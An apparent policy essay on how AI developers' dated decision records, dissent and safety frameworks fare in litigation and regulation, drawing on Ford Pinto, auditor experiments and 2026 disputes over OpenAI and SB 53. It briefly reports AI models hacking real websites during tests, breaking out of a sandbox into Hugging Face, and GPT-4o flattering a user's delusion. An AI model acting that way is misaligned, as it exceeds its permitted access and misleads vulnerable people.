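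Anthropic's pilot report was better in this respect because readers could see its reviewers' doubts. The August report includes a review by Claude, Anthropic's own AI model. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that Claude raised one of the concerns he had about the company's tests. Claude's criticism is useful, but readers can't tell from it whether any employee objected.

Sometimes the record does not exist. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting that disabled safety filters for about 50,000 people vetted by outside vendors. It also disabled the logging of suspicious exchanges between May 2025 and April 2026. An empty log from those months would not show that no misuse occurred, and anyone looking for misuse would have to search the raw transcripts.

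Another reason developers need to keep raw data is that a rationale record can cover only what its writers noticed. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's models had unintended internet access 141,006 times during a test, and in three incidents they hacked real websites. Anthropic found out only when it reviewed old tests after the incidents at OpenAI, so a rationale record written at the time of the test could not have mentioned the problem.

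Later edits can hide what a company originally believed. METR (2026) reviewed two versions of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, dated 11 February and 3 March, and expected the company to update the public version to resemble the second. Corrections are welcome, but someone judging a decision made in February needs the first version. In May, METR also published reviews of both an original and a revised text, and recommended that people read the review of the original.

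The rules can change along with the reports. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic reworded its risk thresholds before the August report. He expects any leading company to adjust a threshold if a model technically crosses it but seems harmless. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts a complaint by the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin that Anthropic keeps a second, weaker "frontier compliance framework" with no binding rules on internal use. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, defended it as necessary for flexibility. A court would have to find out which framework the staff followed when they made the decision.

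The hardest problem to detect is a reason somebody thought of after making the choice. Most of Fischhoff's participants did not realise that knowing the outcome had influenced them. Similarly, a manager who writes up a release after an uneventful first month may sincerely remember more confidence than anyone felt at the time.

### Time stamps and outside copies

A time stamp can prove that nobody has edited a document since a certain date. Software calculates the file's hash, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters even a comma. The developer sends the hash to an independent service, which adds the date and time and digitally signs the result. The service never sees the file, so the developer reveals no secrets. In 2031, an expert can recalculate the hash from the developer's copy and compare it with the one signed in March 2026. If the two match, the file existed in exactly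 that form when the service signed the hash.

A timestamp does not prove that a record is true or that the developer kept no other version. A dishonest company could timestamp ten versions of the monitoring record, with risk estimates from 1% to 10%, and later produce whichever suited it best. This would be harder if the company numbered its records, included the hash of each one in the next, and regularly gave the latest hash to an outsider. A court could then see that there were ten records and demand them all.

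A hash is also useless if the developer loses the file. Depositing a complete copy with an outside evaluator, a regulator or a commercial escrow company (which stores documents for others) would solve this, though the developer would have to trust the recipient to protect trade secrets and dangerous technical details. The reports companies send to the AI Office under the European code already serve partly as deposits. California's quarterly summaries are less useful for this purpose because they leave out most of the evidence.

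Depositing a record before release would prove that the reasons existed before anyone knew how the release turned out, but not that they existed before the managers made up their minds. To get closer to proving that, a developer could have each person involved write down and timestamp an estimate and a recommendation before the meeting at which the managers decide. This would take perhaps half an hour per person and also preserve any dissent.

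## How records protect or expose developers in litigation

A developer that records dated reasons for its decisions, including any dissent, also creates evidence for people who may sue it. In the monitoring example, the developer estimated a 3.8% yearly risk and chose to monitor only the riskiest users. Its head of security estimated 6% and dissented on the record. Suppose an unmonitored user misuses the model in a long conversation in 2027, and the victims sue. The developer's lawyers will want the jury to read its explanation for the decision, but the same record contains the dissent, which the victims' lawyers will want to show the jury.

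### Preservation and discovery

In American federal courts, a company must preserve relevant evidence once it reasonably expects a lawsuit, which may be long before anybody files one. Its lawyers normally issue a litigation hold, an instruction to keep relevant files and switch off automatic deletion. The developer in the example would need one soon after it learned of the misuse.

In discovery, each side must hand over relevant documents if the request is proportionate to the case. The rationale record would be a small part of this, because the victims could also ask for drafts, test logs, meeting notes and chat messages, and could question employees under oath. A judge can restrict who sees trade secrets or dangerous technical details, but the victims' lawyers would normally still get to read a document as important as the rationale record.

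Victims who do not yet know which company was responsible can sue everyone from the developer to the business that deployed the model, and use discovery to find out who controlled the risk (Och, 2026, *Negligence & AI*). Version histories and audit trails can also help a defendant, because they may show early on that a different version of the model, or another company's changes to it, caused the injury.

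Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a judge act when a company loses electronic evidence through failing to take reasonable steps to preserve it, and the evidence cannot be replaced. The judge can order measures to repair the harm to the other side. If the company meant to deprive the other side of the evidence, the judge can tell jurors to presume that it was unfavourable to the company, or even decide the case against the company. In the antitrust case *Epic Games v. Google*, the judge found in 2023 that Google had failed to preserve employees' chat messages, many of which disappeared after 24 hours. He told jurors they could infer that the missing messages would have hurt Google, and Google lost the case.

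### Privilege and the Capital One report

Privilege lets a party withhold certain documents, such as legal advice, from the other side. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the US Supreme Court held that privilege could protect what a company's employees tell its lawyers, but not the underlying facts. A developer could therefore withhold an email asking its lawyers whether partial monitoring might make it liable, but would have to hand over its test results. Copying a lawyer into a discussion between engineers does not make the discussion legal advice.

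A related rule protects "work product", documents that a party or its lawyers prepare because they expect litigation. The record from March 2026 would not qualify, because the developer wrote it to decide how to release a model. A report investigating the accident is more likely to qualify, but the bank Capital One found in 2020 that this protection is easy to lose.

In 2019, a hacker stole data about roughly 100 million of Capital One's customers and applicants. The bank's outside lawyers hired Mandiant, a security company, to investigate. Mandiant already had a contract to help the bank with security incidents, and the new agreement covered the same work under the lawyers' direction. Customers sued and asked for Mandiant's report. A federal magistrate judge in Virginia ordered the bank to hand it over, and a district judge upheld the order.

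The bank had not shown that the report would have been substantially different if it had not expected litigation. It had first paid Mandiant from a budget for business expenses, and it had shared the report with about 50 employees, four regulators and an accounting firm. An AI developer that hires an outside evaluator after an accident, and uses the findings to repair its model, could easily make the same mistakes.

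One solution is to commission two investigations, one for the engineers and another for the lawyers. This costs more, and it tempts a company to keep the most useful findings out of the engineers' version. Privilege would also do little for a developer that wanted to use its rationale records to prove it had been careful, since a court will not normally let a party rely on a document while withholding it from the other side.

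### Getting the record before the jury

Hearsay rules generally bar a party from using a statement made outside court to prove that the statement is true. But a company's own statements, including what its employees say about their work, are not hearsay when its opponent uses them. The victims could therefore use the head of security's dissent as evidence that the risk was 6%. The developer would need an exception to use its own estimate to prove that the risk was 3.8%.

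The hearsay exception most likely to apply is the one for records that a business makes regularly and at the time of the events. In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), the US Supreme Court refused to apply an earlier version of this exception to a railway's accident report, because such reports were mainly useful for lawsuits, not for running trains. A developer that records every release decision in the same format should have a better chance of getting its records admitted than the railway did. But the same routine would defeat a claim that the records were protected work product, so a developer can seldom use the exception and also withhold the records on that ground.

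Often the developer will not need the exception, because it can offer the record only to show what its managers had read and considered when they made the decision. Such evidence is valuable in a negligence case and is the best argument for keeping records. Without a record, the jury must rely on witnesses' memories of a decision made years earlier, and knowing about the accident may have distorted those memories.

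### What the Ford Pinto documents showed

The Ford Pinto case makes companies afraid to write down safety decisions more often than any other. In May 1972, Lilly Gray's six-month-old Pinto stalled on a California freeway and burst into flames when another car hit it from behind at 28 to 37 miles per hour. Gray died of her burns, and her 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw, survived with severe injuries. A jury awarded Grimshaw about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages. The trial judge reduced the punitive damages to $3.5 million, and the California Court of Appeal upheld the result in *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co* (1981).

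In 1973, the year after the crash, Ford staff wrote a memo calculating that an $11 fix per vehicle would cost more than the burn deaths and injuries it would prevent. They wrote it in response to a proposed federal rule on fuel leaks when vehicles roll over, and it covered 12.5 million cars and light trucks from all manufacturers. The memo is often wrongly described as a calculation about the Pinto's design.

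| Estimate in the 1973 memo | Amount |
|---|---|
| Cost of changing 12.5 million vehicles at $11 each | About $137 million |
| Deaths prevented each year | 180 |
| Serious burn injuries prevented each year | 180 |
| Value of the benefits | $49.5 million |

The memo based its values for deaths and injuries on figures from the federal road safety agency. A jury would still have found it unpleasant to read, but it was not a decision to leave the Pinto's fuel tank unprotected. The popular belief that it was has persisted. MacCoun's *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations* described Ford as having decided against an $11 change to each Pinto.

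The court discussed a different document, a cost report known as Exhibit 125. Ford engineers presented it at a management meeting in April 1971, six months before Ford built Gray's car. They recommended waiting until 1976, instead of 1974, to fit all Ford cars with a protective "flak suit" or a bladder for the fuel tank. Either would have cost $4 to $8 a car, and the delay would save $20.9 million. The court held that jurors could reasonably infer that managers had put off a cheap safety measure to increase profits.

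Ford's crash tests were at least as damaging. When a production Pinto hit a fixed barrier at 21 miles per hour, its fuel tank was punctured. Engineers had passed the test results up to the executives who approved the car, so Ford could not credibly say that only junior staff knew. The court also approved the use of a film and a report of a similar test as evidence of Ford's awareness. It rejected Ford's objection to a cost study for a different car; Harley Copp, a former Ford executive, said the study applied equally to the Pinto.

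Ford could not have kept Copp's testimony from the jury by writing less down. Copp, who had been in charge of the crash tests, testified that top management knew about the danger and the cheap remedies, and went ahead to save money. He also recalled two engineers complaining that management would not make any design change that cost money.

The appeal court described the evidence in the light most favourable to the side that had won at trial, as appeal courts normally do, so its account is not neutral. On that account, Ford's main problem was its decision to reject changes that would have cost $15.30 a car and made the tank safe when struck at 34 to 38 miles per hour by a car the size of the one that hit Gray. A fuller record of Ford's reasons might only have strengthened the case against it. A developer with a better decision to defend needs to know whether jurors would punish it merely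 for weighing safety against cost.

### Jurors and cost-benefit analysis

Viscusi (2000), in *Corporate Risk Analysis*, had almost 500 people eligible for jury service each consider a car accident. The versions differed in whether the manufacturer had analysed the risk beforehand, and in what kind of analysis it had done. Under the Hand formula, a sound analysis showing that a precaution cost more than it was worth should help the manufacturer. According to the paper's abstract, it did not make punitive damages any less likely. According to the abstract of an earlier version, such analyses made punitive awards more frequent.

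The mock jurors imposed larger penalties when a company had placed a higher value on human life, because they used its figure as an anchor, a starting point for their own numbers. Yet a company that uses a higher value will find more precautions worthwhile, so it should be safer. A developer that followed government practice in valuing lives could therefore be punished more heavily than one that used a lower figure.

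Viscusi sees the same reaction in real verdicts. In 1999, a Los Angeles jury ordered General Motors to pay $4.8 billion in punitive damages to people burned in a Chevrolet Malibu, partly because the company had analysed the cost of preventing such fires. Another jury ordered Chrysler to pay $250 million after a six-year-old boy died when a minivan's rear door opened in a crash. Courts later reduced the first award and set aside the second.

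Chrysler's new latch would have cost 50 cents a vehicle, plus $100,000 for tools. Viscusi suspects that jurors in such cases compare the 50 cents with the death that occurred and ignore how unlikely it was. The criticism is fair, but it does not show that the jury was wrong about the latch. For a million vans, the change would have cost $600,000, a low price for saving even one child. Chrysler's defence depended on its belief that the old latch posed no significant risk. Jurors who disagreed could have condemned the company for misjudging the risk, without objecting to its weighing risk against cost.

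Viscusi is surely right that a company should be liable for a bad decision about risk and cost, and never for having done the analysis. He also argues that an analysis showing costs exceeded benefits should defeat both punitive damages and a negligence claim. This is true only if the analysis was sound, and a court cannot take the company's word for that. In the monitoring example, the victims would argue that 3.8% was too low and that the head of security had been right.

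Two later papers suggest that how a trial handles such evidence matters. Viscusi found in *Punitive Damages* that awards varied with how lawyers presented the company's analysis. In a second experiment, though, mock jurors were unwilling or unable to follow model instructions. Viscusi reports in *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts* that jurors made particularly large errors in applying negligence rules when the probability of harm was low and the loss was large, as with the gravest risks from frontier AI. State judges made fewer mistakes than jurors in assessing damages and risks, so a developer with a careful but unsentimental risk analysis might prefer a judge to decide.

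### Experiments with auditors' records

Auditors are a closer comparison for AI developers than car makers are, because they keep working papers that set out their evidence and reasoning. In *The Impact of Audit Evidence Documentation on Jurors' Negligence Verdicts*, Backof (2015) found that jurors were more likely to judge an auditor negligent when these papers showed, on its own, that the auditor had considered other ways to treat a disputed item in a company's accounts. This record made the error in the accounts seem more foreseeable, since the auditor had evidently thought about the issue.

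This suggests that rationale records listing rejected options could hurt developers in court. The effect may be weaker for broad dangers that AI developers already acknowledge in public, such as cyberattacks, and stronger for a narrow danger that only one employee had raised. The head of security's remark that the tests did not include long conversations would be very useful to the victims, because it identifies the exact gap that allowed the misuse.

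The law can change how much a record helps. American auditors must document their work under a standard that their regulator adopted partly to reduce auditors' exposure to litigation. *The Impact of Requiring Audit Documentation on Judgments of Audit Quality* describes an experiment that tested whether law students, standing in for legal professionals, gave the auditor in a failed audit credit for investigating evidence that did not fit.

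| | Auditor investigated and recorded it | Auditor investigated but did not record it |
|---|---|---|
| No duty to record | Less responsible for the failure | Less responsible for the failure |
| Duty to record | Less responsible for the failure | No significant reduction |

When the law required a record, the students gave the auditor credit only for documented work. Without that requirement, they also gave credit for undocumented work, and documentation made no significant difference. As California, New York and the EU require more records of AI safety work, developers may likewise lose credit for precautions they took but did not document.

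Jurors may also expect more of a developer with an impressive record of testing than of a competitor that tested little. *Malleable Standards of Care Required by Jurors When Assessing Auditor Negligence* (Maksymov and Nelson, 2017) found in four experiments that jurors based their idea of a prudent audit partly on the quality of the audit they were judging. One experiment varied the size of the sample the auditor had tested. A better audit made the auditor look more careful, but it also raised the standard that jurors applied, which cancelled out some of the benefit.

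Publicly drawing attention to a problem can also backfire. *Effects of the concept release on the auditor's reporting model*, a thesis, tested reports in which the auditor added a paragraph emphasising some matter in the accounts. It found more verdicts against the auditor when the report had such a paragraph, even if the paragraph had nothing to do with what later went wrong. It did not find that the paragraph's content changed the size of the awards. A developer that highlights one danger in a system card might likewise be more likely to lose in court when a different danger causes harm.

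These experiments all concern financial losses and a profession with long-established duties, so they may not predict how jurors would react to an AI company whose product had injured someone. But they give reason to doubt that a good record always protects the company that wrote it.

### How the 2026 complaints use OpenAI's words

People suing OpenAI have obtained internal evidence without waiting for discovery. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed on 1 June, relies heavily on press reports, statements by former employees, and testimony from the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. It also quotes the private diary of OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, which became evidence in that trial. Many of the complaint's allegations are second-hand, and no court has yet decided whether they are true.

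Florida's main example is GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. The state alleges that OpenAI brought the launch forward to beat Google, replaced months of testing with a one-week evaluation, and went ahead after Altman personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time. An employee said colleagues had "planned the launch after-party prior to knowing if it was safe to launch". Florida uses these warnings to argue that OpenAI was grossly negligent, which requires more than ordinary carelessness. Proof that OpenAI knew would also help the state win civil penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation of its consumer protection law, although a violation also counts as wilful if the company should have known.

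Florida also uses OpenAI's published safety research as evidence against it. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI disclosed that the model might respond to unsafe requests with advice on committing crimes. The Florida Attorney General cites this as proof that OpenAI has known about the danger for years. The disclosure is good evidence that OpenAI knew about the danger but poor evidence that it neglected it, because OpenAI also described its efforts to reduce such answers. If courts treated every disclosed weakness as an admission of fault, developers would soon publish vaguer reports.

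An internal warning that would be unremarkable by itself becomes much more damaging when a lawyer can put it next to a public promise of safety. OpenAI, for example, advertised that "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default", which Florida calls a fraudulent misrepresentation.

Safety frameworks carry the same danger. Florida alleges that OpenAI treated its framework as an afterthought when it tested GPT-4o. Och warns that plaintiffs can present a company's aspirational language as a duty the company imposed on itself and then failed to meet. She still advises companies to adopt policies, but realistic ones that they can prove they follow.

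A private suit similarly relies on OpenAI's own statements. In its *Complaint*, Tech Justice Law represents Michael Lines, a Californian with bipolar disorder who attempted suicide in March 2025. He alleges that GPT-4o encouraged his belief that he was Jesus Christ. His lawyers contrast GPT-4o's one week of testing with more than six months for GPT-4, and cite a tester who said that some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities became apparent only after two months. They also quote OpenAI's descriptions of its system for detecting harmful conversations to show that it could have intervened.

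The complaint also cites OpenAI's later admissions that GPT-4o gave "overly supportive but disingenuous" answers and that its safeguards worked less reliably in long conversations. After OpenAI updated ChatGPT in October 2025 to respond better to people in distress, GPT-4o refused to speak to Lines as God. Tech Justice Law argues that this proves OpenAI had the means to protect him all along. But as with Tesla's recall, a later improvement does not by itself show what was possible earlier. California's courts generally exclude later improvements as proof of negligence, but since *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) they have allowed them as evidence in strict product liability claims. Lines makes both kinds of claim.

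OpenAI could best defend its testing with a document from May 2024 explaining why a week was enough, perhaps because much of the earlier testing of GPT-4 still applied. Without one, the jury will hear the employee's remark about the party, followed by executives' recollections of why they were confident. The lack of a written record can also look bad in itself. After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023 and he returned, an outside investigation examined his conduct. Florida cites reports that nobody wrote up the findings, and presents this as a sign that the investigation was meant to limit transparency.

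### The incentive to write nothing down

A developer's lawyers may still advise its staff to discuss difficult decisions by phone. Suppose the developer would lose half of its lawsuits if it kept no records. A record would reduce this to 35% if the reasoning looked sound to the jury, and increase it to 80% if the reasoning looked poor. These figures are invented, but they show how the incentive works. If p is the chance that the reasoning will look sound, keeping a record helps the developer only when:

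0.35p + 0.80(1 − p) < 0.50

This is true when p is above two-thirds, and hindsight bias lowers p. The developer will also have some idea in advance which decisions would look bad, so it could document the ones it is comfortable with and leave the doubtful ones unrecorded, even though a court most needs to understand those.

A duty to keep records addresses this problem better than sanctions for destroying evidence, which apply only to evidence that once existed. If the duty led jurors to distrust developers without records, so that those developers lost 65% of the time instead of half, a developer would benefit from keeping a record whenever p was above one-third. The law students' reaction in *The Impact of Requiring Audit Documentation on Judgments of Audit Quality* gives some reason to expect such distrust. But the duty must cover the reasons for a decision. Otherwise, a developer could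 comply by filing test results without explaining why it thought they were good enough.

The European Union has taken another approach in Article 9 of its new product liability directive, which lets an injured person with a plausible claim ask the court to make the company disclose relevant evidence. The request must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. The court can also order the company to present the evidence in an easily understandable form, which would help when the evidence is millions of lines of test logs. In *A new liability framework for products and AI*, Kennedys expects the change to be large in countries such as France and Germany, where parties to a lawsuit usually disclose few documents.

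If the company fails to disclose the evidence, Article 10 requires the court to presume that the product was defective, so hiding a bad test result would be a poor strategy. The company can try to rebut the presumption, and the injured person must still prove damage and causation, although the directive sometimes makes causation easier to prove as well.

Article 9 covers only evidence "at the defendant's disposal", however. A developer that never recorded its reasons has nothing to disclose, so it would seem to escape this presumption. It might face another, because a court must presume a defect if technical complexity makes the defect excessively difficult to prove and the injured person shows that it is likely. A developer without records would then struggle to rebut that presumption or to use the development-risks defence. The directive thus gives developers good reason to keep test results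 and copies of research, but less reason to record dissent or rejected options, because liability under it is strict.

### Protected reporting in medicine and aviation

Some industries encourage candour by limiting how lawyers and regulators can use safety reports. In American medicine, the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 lets hospitals send error reports to specialised safety organisations, which look for patterns across hospitals. The reports and the analysis are privileged, with a few exceptions. Patients can still get their medical records and question the staff who treated them.

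Hospitals have a reason to send every awkward record through this protected system. In *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital* (2017), the Florida Supreme Court held that a hospital could not withhold state-mandated reports of harmful incidents merely by placing them there.

In aviation, pilots and others can report mistakes to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). NASA removes names from the reports. If a pilot breaks a rule unintentionally and reports it within ten days, the FAA will generally not impose a penalty, but this protection does not cover crimes or accidents. After a crash, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates, and federal law forbids the use of its accident report in a lawsuit for damages. Courts can admit its investigators' factual reports, so victims can use the facts investigators found but must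 prove the cause themselves.

| System | What it protects | What injured people can still use |
|---|---|---|
| Patient safety organisations | Error reports and analysis made for the organisation | Medical records, staff testimony and reports kept for other purposes |
| Aviation Safety Reporting System | The reporter's identity and, in most cases, the reporter from FAA penalties | Other evidence of what happened |
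| National Transportation Safety Board | The Board's own report on the accident and its cause | Investigators' factual reports |

An AI developer cannot count on similar protection from the courts. In *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital* (1970), a federal judge protected a hospital's reviews of its own care, and some lawyers hoped this would grow into a general privilege for self-criticism. Many courts have since rejected or narrowed that privilege. In *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises* (1992), a federal appeals court refused to protect the minutes of a ship's safety committee meetings held before an accident. It reasoned that companies already have many other reasons to conduct routine safety reviews, including avoiding lawsuits.

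That reasoning is only partly convincing for frontier AI. Developers have strong reasons to test their models but less reason to write down frank doubts about the results, and the experiments on auditors suggest that doing so can be expensive. A wider privilege would encourage frankness, but it would also protect companies that knew about a danger and ignored it. In *Grimshaw*, it might have kept the crash tests and Exhibit 125 from the jury.

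People injured by AI have fewer other sources of evidence than patients do. A patient's medical record and the staff who treated her provide evidence of what happened, even without the hospital's own analysis. Someone injured by a model may have a copy of a conversation, but the developer holds nearly all the evidence of what it knew and why it released the model. If the law made records of the developer's reasoning privileged, many victims would lose their best evidence about the decision they were suing over.

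A narrower rule would do less harm. Legislators could protect only the near-miss reports that developers share with each other or with an independent body, and the analysis of those reports. Test results, logs and the record of the release decision would remain open to discovery, even if the developer had shared copies along with a report. Developers could then learn from each other's failures without hiding the evidence about a particular injury, but the rule would not make anyone more willing to record dissent before a release.

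Changing what happens after discovery may help more with that. Courts could let victims read the developer's analysis and attack its estimates, but forbid their lawyers from arguing that weighing costs against safety was itself malicious. Judges could also set punitive damages instead of juries, because Viscusi's mock jurors did not reliably follow instructions. Juries have a right to decide some of these questions, so in places this would require a change in the law. The head of security's 6% estimate would still be in evidence, and the developer would still have to explain why it preferred 3.8%.

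## How regulators judge decisions taken under earlier standards

A regulator can ask for a developer's records the week after a decision, before anyone knows how it will turn out, while a jury usually sees them only after somebody has been hurt. A regulator can also demand a change without finding anyone at fault. Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, for example, the European Commission can ask a developer to reduce a serious risk or withdraw a model. And because a regulator can publish its standard in advance, someone judging an old decision can look up the rule instead of reconstructing what careful developers did at the time.

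These advantages shrink when an accident prompts the investigation. At the end of September 2026, California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI as part of an inquiry into the Hugging Face incident (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The officials reading OpenAI's answers know what happened after the decisions they are judging, as jurors would, and experiments on judges and insolvency specialists give little reason to think that expertise protects against hindsight bias.

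### Holding a developer to its own framework

California's SB 53 sets almost no safety standard of its own. It requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework (reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including danger thresholds, outside assessment and the internal use of models, but the Act does not specify how strict that approach must be.

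Past decisions are easier to judge when the developer wrote the standard before making them, because an official can compare the two without knowing what other companies were doing. But the comparison depends on clear wording, and companies first wrote their frameworks as voluntary policies, not as rules for a court to enforce.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect. It was the first model the company treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains that the company had no definitive evidence that the model had this capability but could not rule it out.

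Within days, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the group thought OpenAI had met the condition for a promise in its own framework and then not kept the promise.

A table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists the safeguards OpenAI promises for models with High cybersecurity capability. They include safeguards against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment", with no further condition. The next column describes the danger as models that might get around OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

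OpenAI replied that it needed these safeguards only for a model with both capabilities, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown long-range autonomy. It called its own wording "ambiguous" and promised to clarify it in future versions. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, answered that the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

Calvin's reading fits the text better, because the safeguards column contains no exception. But OpenAI's account of the purpose is plausible, since the framework describes this danger as a combination of the two capabilities.

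The outcome depended almost entirely on whether the promise applied, because if it did, OpenAI would have struggled to show that it had kept it. OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that its monitoring of internal use, which did not work in real time, would not have been adequate for a formal report on safeguards against internal risks.

If OpenAI's reading was right, the remaining question was whether the model had long-range autonomy. The company had no robust test for that, so it relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgment. The Midas Project objected that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI had also assumed that the model had High cybersecurity capability because it could not rule that out, yet it concluded that the model lacked long-range autonomy despite being unable to measure it well.

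None of this settles whether it was safe to use the model widely inside OpenAI. Because the law enforces a company's own words, a badly drafted sentence could decide the case for or against the state, whether the use was harmless or reckless.

The usual rules for interpreting documents don't clearly favour either side. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, which would hurt OpenAI, but they also tend to interpret narrowly any law that imposes penalties, which would help it. Both rules arguably apply to a framework under SB 53, because the company writes it and a law with penalties makes it binding.

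Honest misinterpretation is only a partial defence under SB 53. The law forbids a large developer to make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. That exception could protect OpenAI's public statement that it was "confident" it had complied. It does not cover the separate duty to follow the framework, so a company that sincerely misread its own promise could still owe a penalty for breaking it.

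The attorney general's office declined to confirm or deny any investigation. The question came up again in July, because the models that broke into Hugging Face had reportedly operated on their own for days. Nolan's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean...* (2026) reports that Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, asked where the safeguards were now. That is a fair question about the models OpenAI was running in July, but their autonomy is weak evidence about GPT-5.3-Codex, an earlier model. Someone judging the February release should ask what the substitute tests showed at the time.

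### Which version of a framework applies

SB 53 does not specify which version of a revised framework governs an old decision. The natural answer is the version in force when the developer made the decision, since a developer cannot comply with a version that does not exist yet. For GPT-5.3-Codex, that was the April 2025 version. OpenAI published a clarification of the framework in the system card when it released the model. If the clarification changed the framework's meaning rather than just explaining it, it was an amendment, and OpenAI would have had to justify it as one.

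A developer has 30 days to publish a material change to its framework, so the published version can be out of date. Suppose a developer removes a required test from its framework on 1 June, releases a model without running the test on 10 June, and publishes the new version on 30 June. On the release date, the developer would appear to outsiders to be violating its own framework. The developer would answer that the new version already applied. The 30-day allowance supports this, because it would be pointless if changes took effect only on publication. An enforcer would need dated internal copies to check that the developer dropped the test before the release and not after somebody complained.

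The answer is also different for a model that stays in use. If a developer released a hosted model under one version of a standard and is still running it when the next takes effect, the developer would have to follow the new version from then on, wherever that version covers models already in use. Regulators would then judge the release under the earlier version and the continued operation under the new one.

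On 28 May 2026, OpenAI announced a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company identifies as its framework for the purposes of SB 53. The older Preparedness Framework remains in use, but OpenAI (2026) describes it as including internal practices that go beyond what the law requires. The company can therefore argue that breaking a promise found only in the older document no longer violates SB 53. That argument is weaker for breaches in February, before the new document was published.

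OpenAI announced in August that it was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework, because most of the text dated from December 2023 and no longer fitted the systems it was building, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). Anyone judging OpenAI's decisions from 2026 will need to establish which document was binding and which version was current.

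### Penalties and the reward for weak promises

The two OpenAI documents define the highest level of cybersecurity danger in almost the same words, but only the Preparedness Framework commits OpenAI to halting further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. In the newer document, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable. If only the newer document is binding, California can enforce only this weaker promise.

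A law that holds developers to their own promises gives them a reason to promise less. A company that runs nine of the ten tests it promised has broken the law, even if a competitor complied by promising and running only three. Johnston similarly described SB 53's floor as low, since a company can adopt almost any plan and change it as needed. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. This is consistent with that incentive, but competition between the companies could explain it just as well.

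Developers have some reasons not to write a weak framework. Critics and customers can read it, and SB 53 preserves duties under other laws, so a developer that kept a weak promise could still be negligent.

New York's RAISE Act has similar penalties:

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|
| Who can sue for penalties | Attorney general only | Attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
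| Maximum before amendments | $10 million | $10 million and $30 million |
| Other agency involved | Office of Emergency Services, which receives reports | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |

A California Legislature analysis lists the lower maximum penalty among several changes that softened SB 53. Morrison Foerster gives the New York penalty figures. A developer that fails to file its disclosures in New York also owes $1,000 a day, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*. New York's new office can also make rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. That power could matter more than the fines, because an office with expert staff could clarify a vague duty before anyone breaks it.

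These sums are small for large developers, which by definition have more than $500 million in annual revenue. One million dollars is less than 0.2% of that. In the monitoring example, a developer that promised to monitor every user and then did not would save $2 million a year and owe at most $1 million, unless a court counted several violations, and SB 53 does not explain how to count them.

The law also has gaps. KQED reports that OpenAI did not have to tell the state about the July break-in, because SB 53 covers only incidents that injure or kill someone or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. In August, the company asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. In September, Midas made a second allegation, that OpenAI had not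 published risk assessments it had committed to for its Astra models, according to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). This complaint should be easier to resolve than the first, since an official can check whether a document exists without interpreting a disputed phrase.

### Requiring upgrades without blaming anyone

Nuclear regulators have long had to decide what to do about plants that met the rules when they were built but would not meet newer ones. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission calls a change it imposes on an existing plant a backfit. Under its 1988 backfitting rule, the Commission must normally show that the change would substantially increase protection and that the increase justifies the cost.

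The Commission need not make that case if the plant does not comply with its licence or an existing rule, or if the public would not be adequately protected without the change. A federal appeals court threw out an earlier version of the rule in 1987 because it would have let the Commission consider costs even when adequate protection was at stake.

The Commission used the exception for adequate protection after the Fukushima disaster. In March 2012 it ordered American plants to prepare for natural disasters worse than the ones their designers had planned for. Owners had to obtain new equipment and write new procedures, but the Commission issued the order without accusing them of past carelessness.

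The same approach would work in the monitoring example. Suppose the developer follows its March 2026 record and monitors only its riskiest users, and serious misuse occurs within a year. The misuse raises the best estimate of the yearly risk from 3.8% to about 11.5%. Monitoring everyone else would now prevent about $2.9 million of expected harm a year for $1.4 million. A regulator could order the wider monitoring immediately and still accept that the March decision had been reasonable. A jury in a negligence case, however, can compensate the victim only by finding that the developer was at fault.

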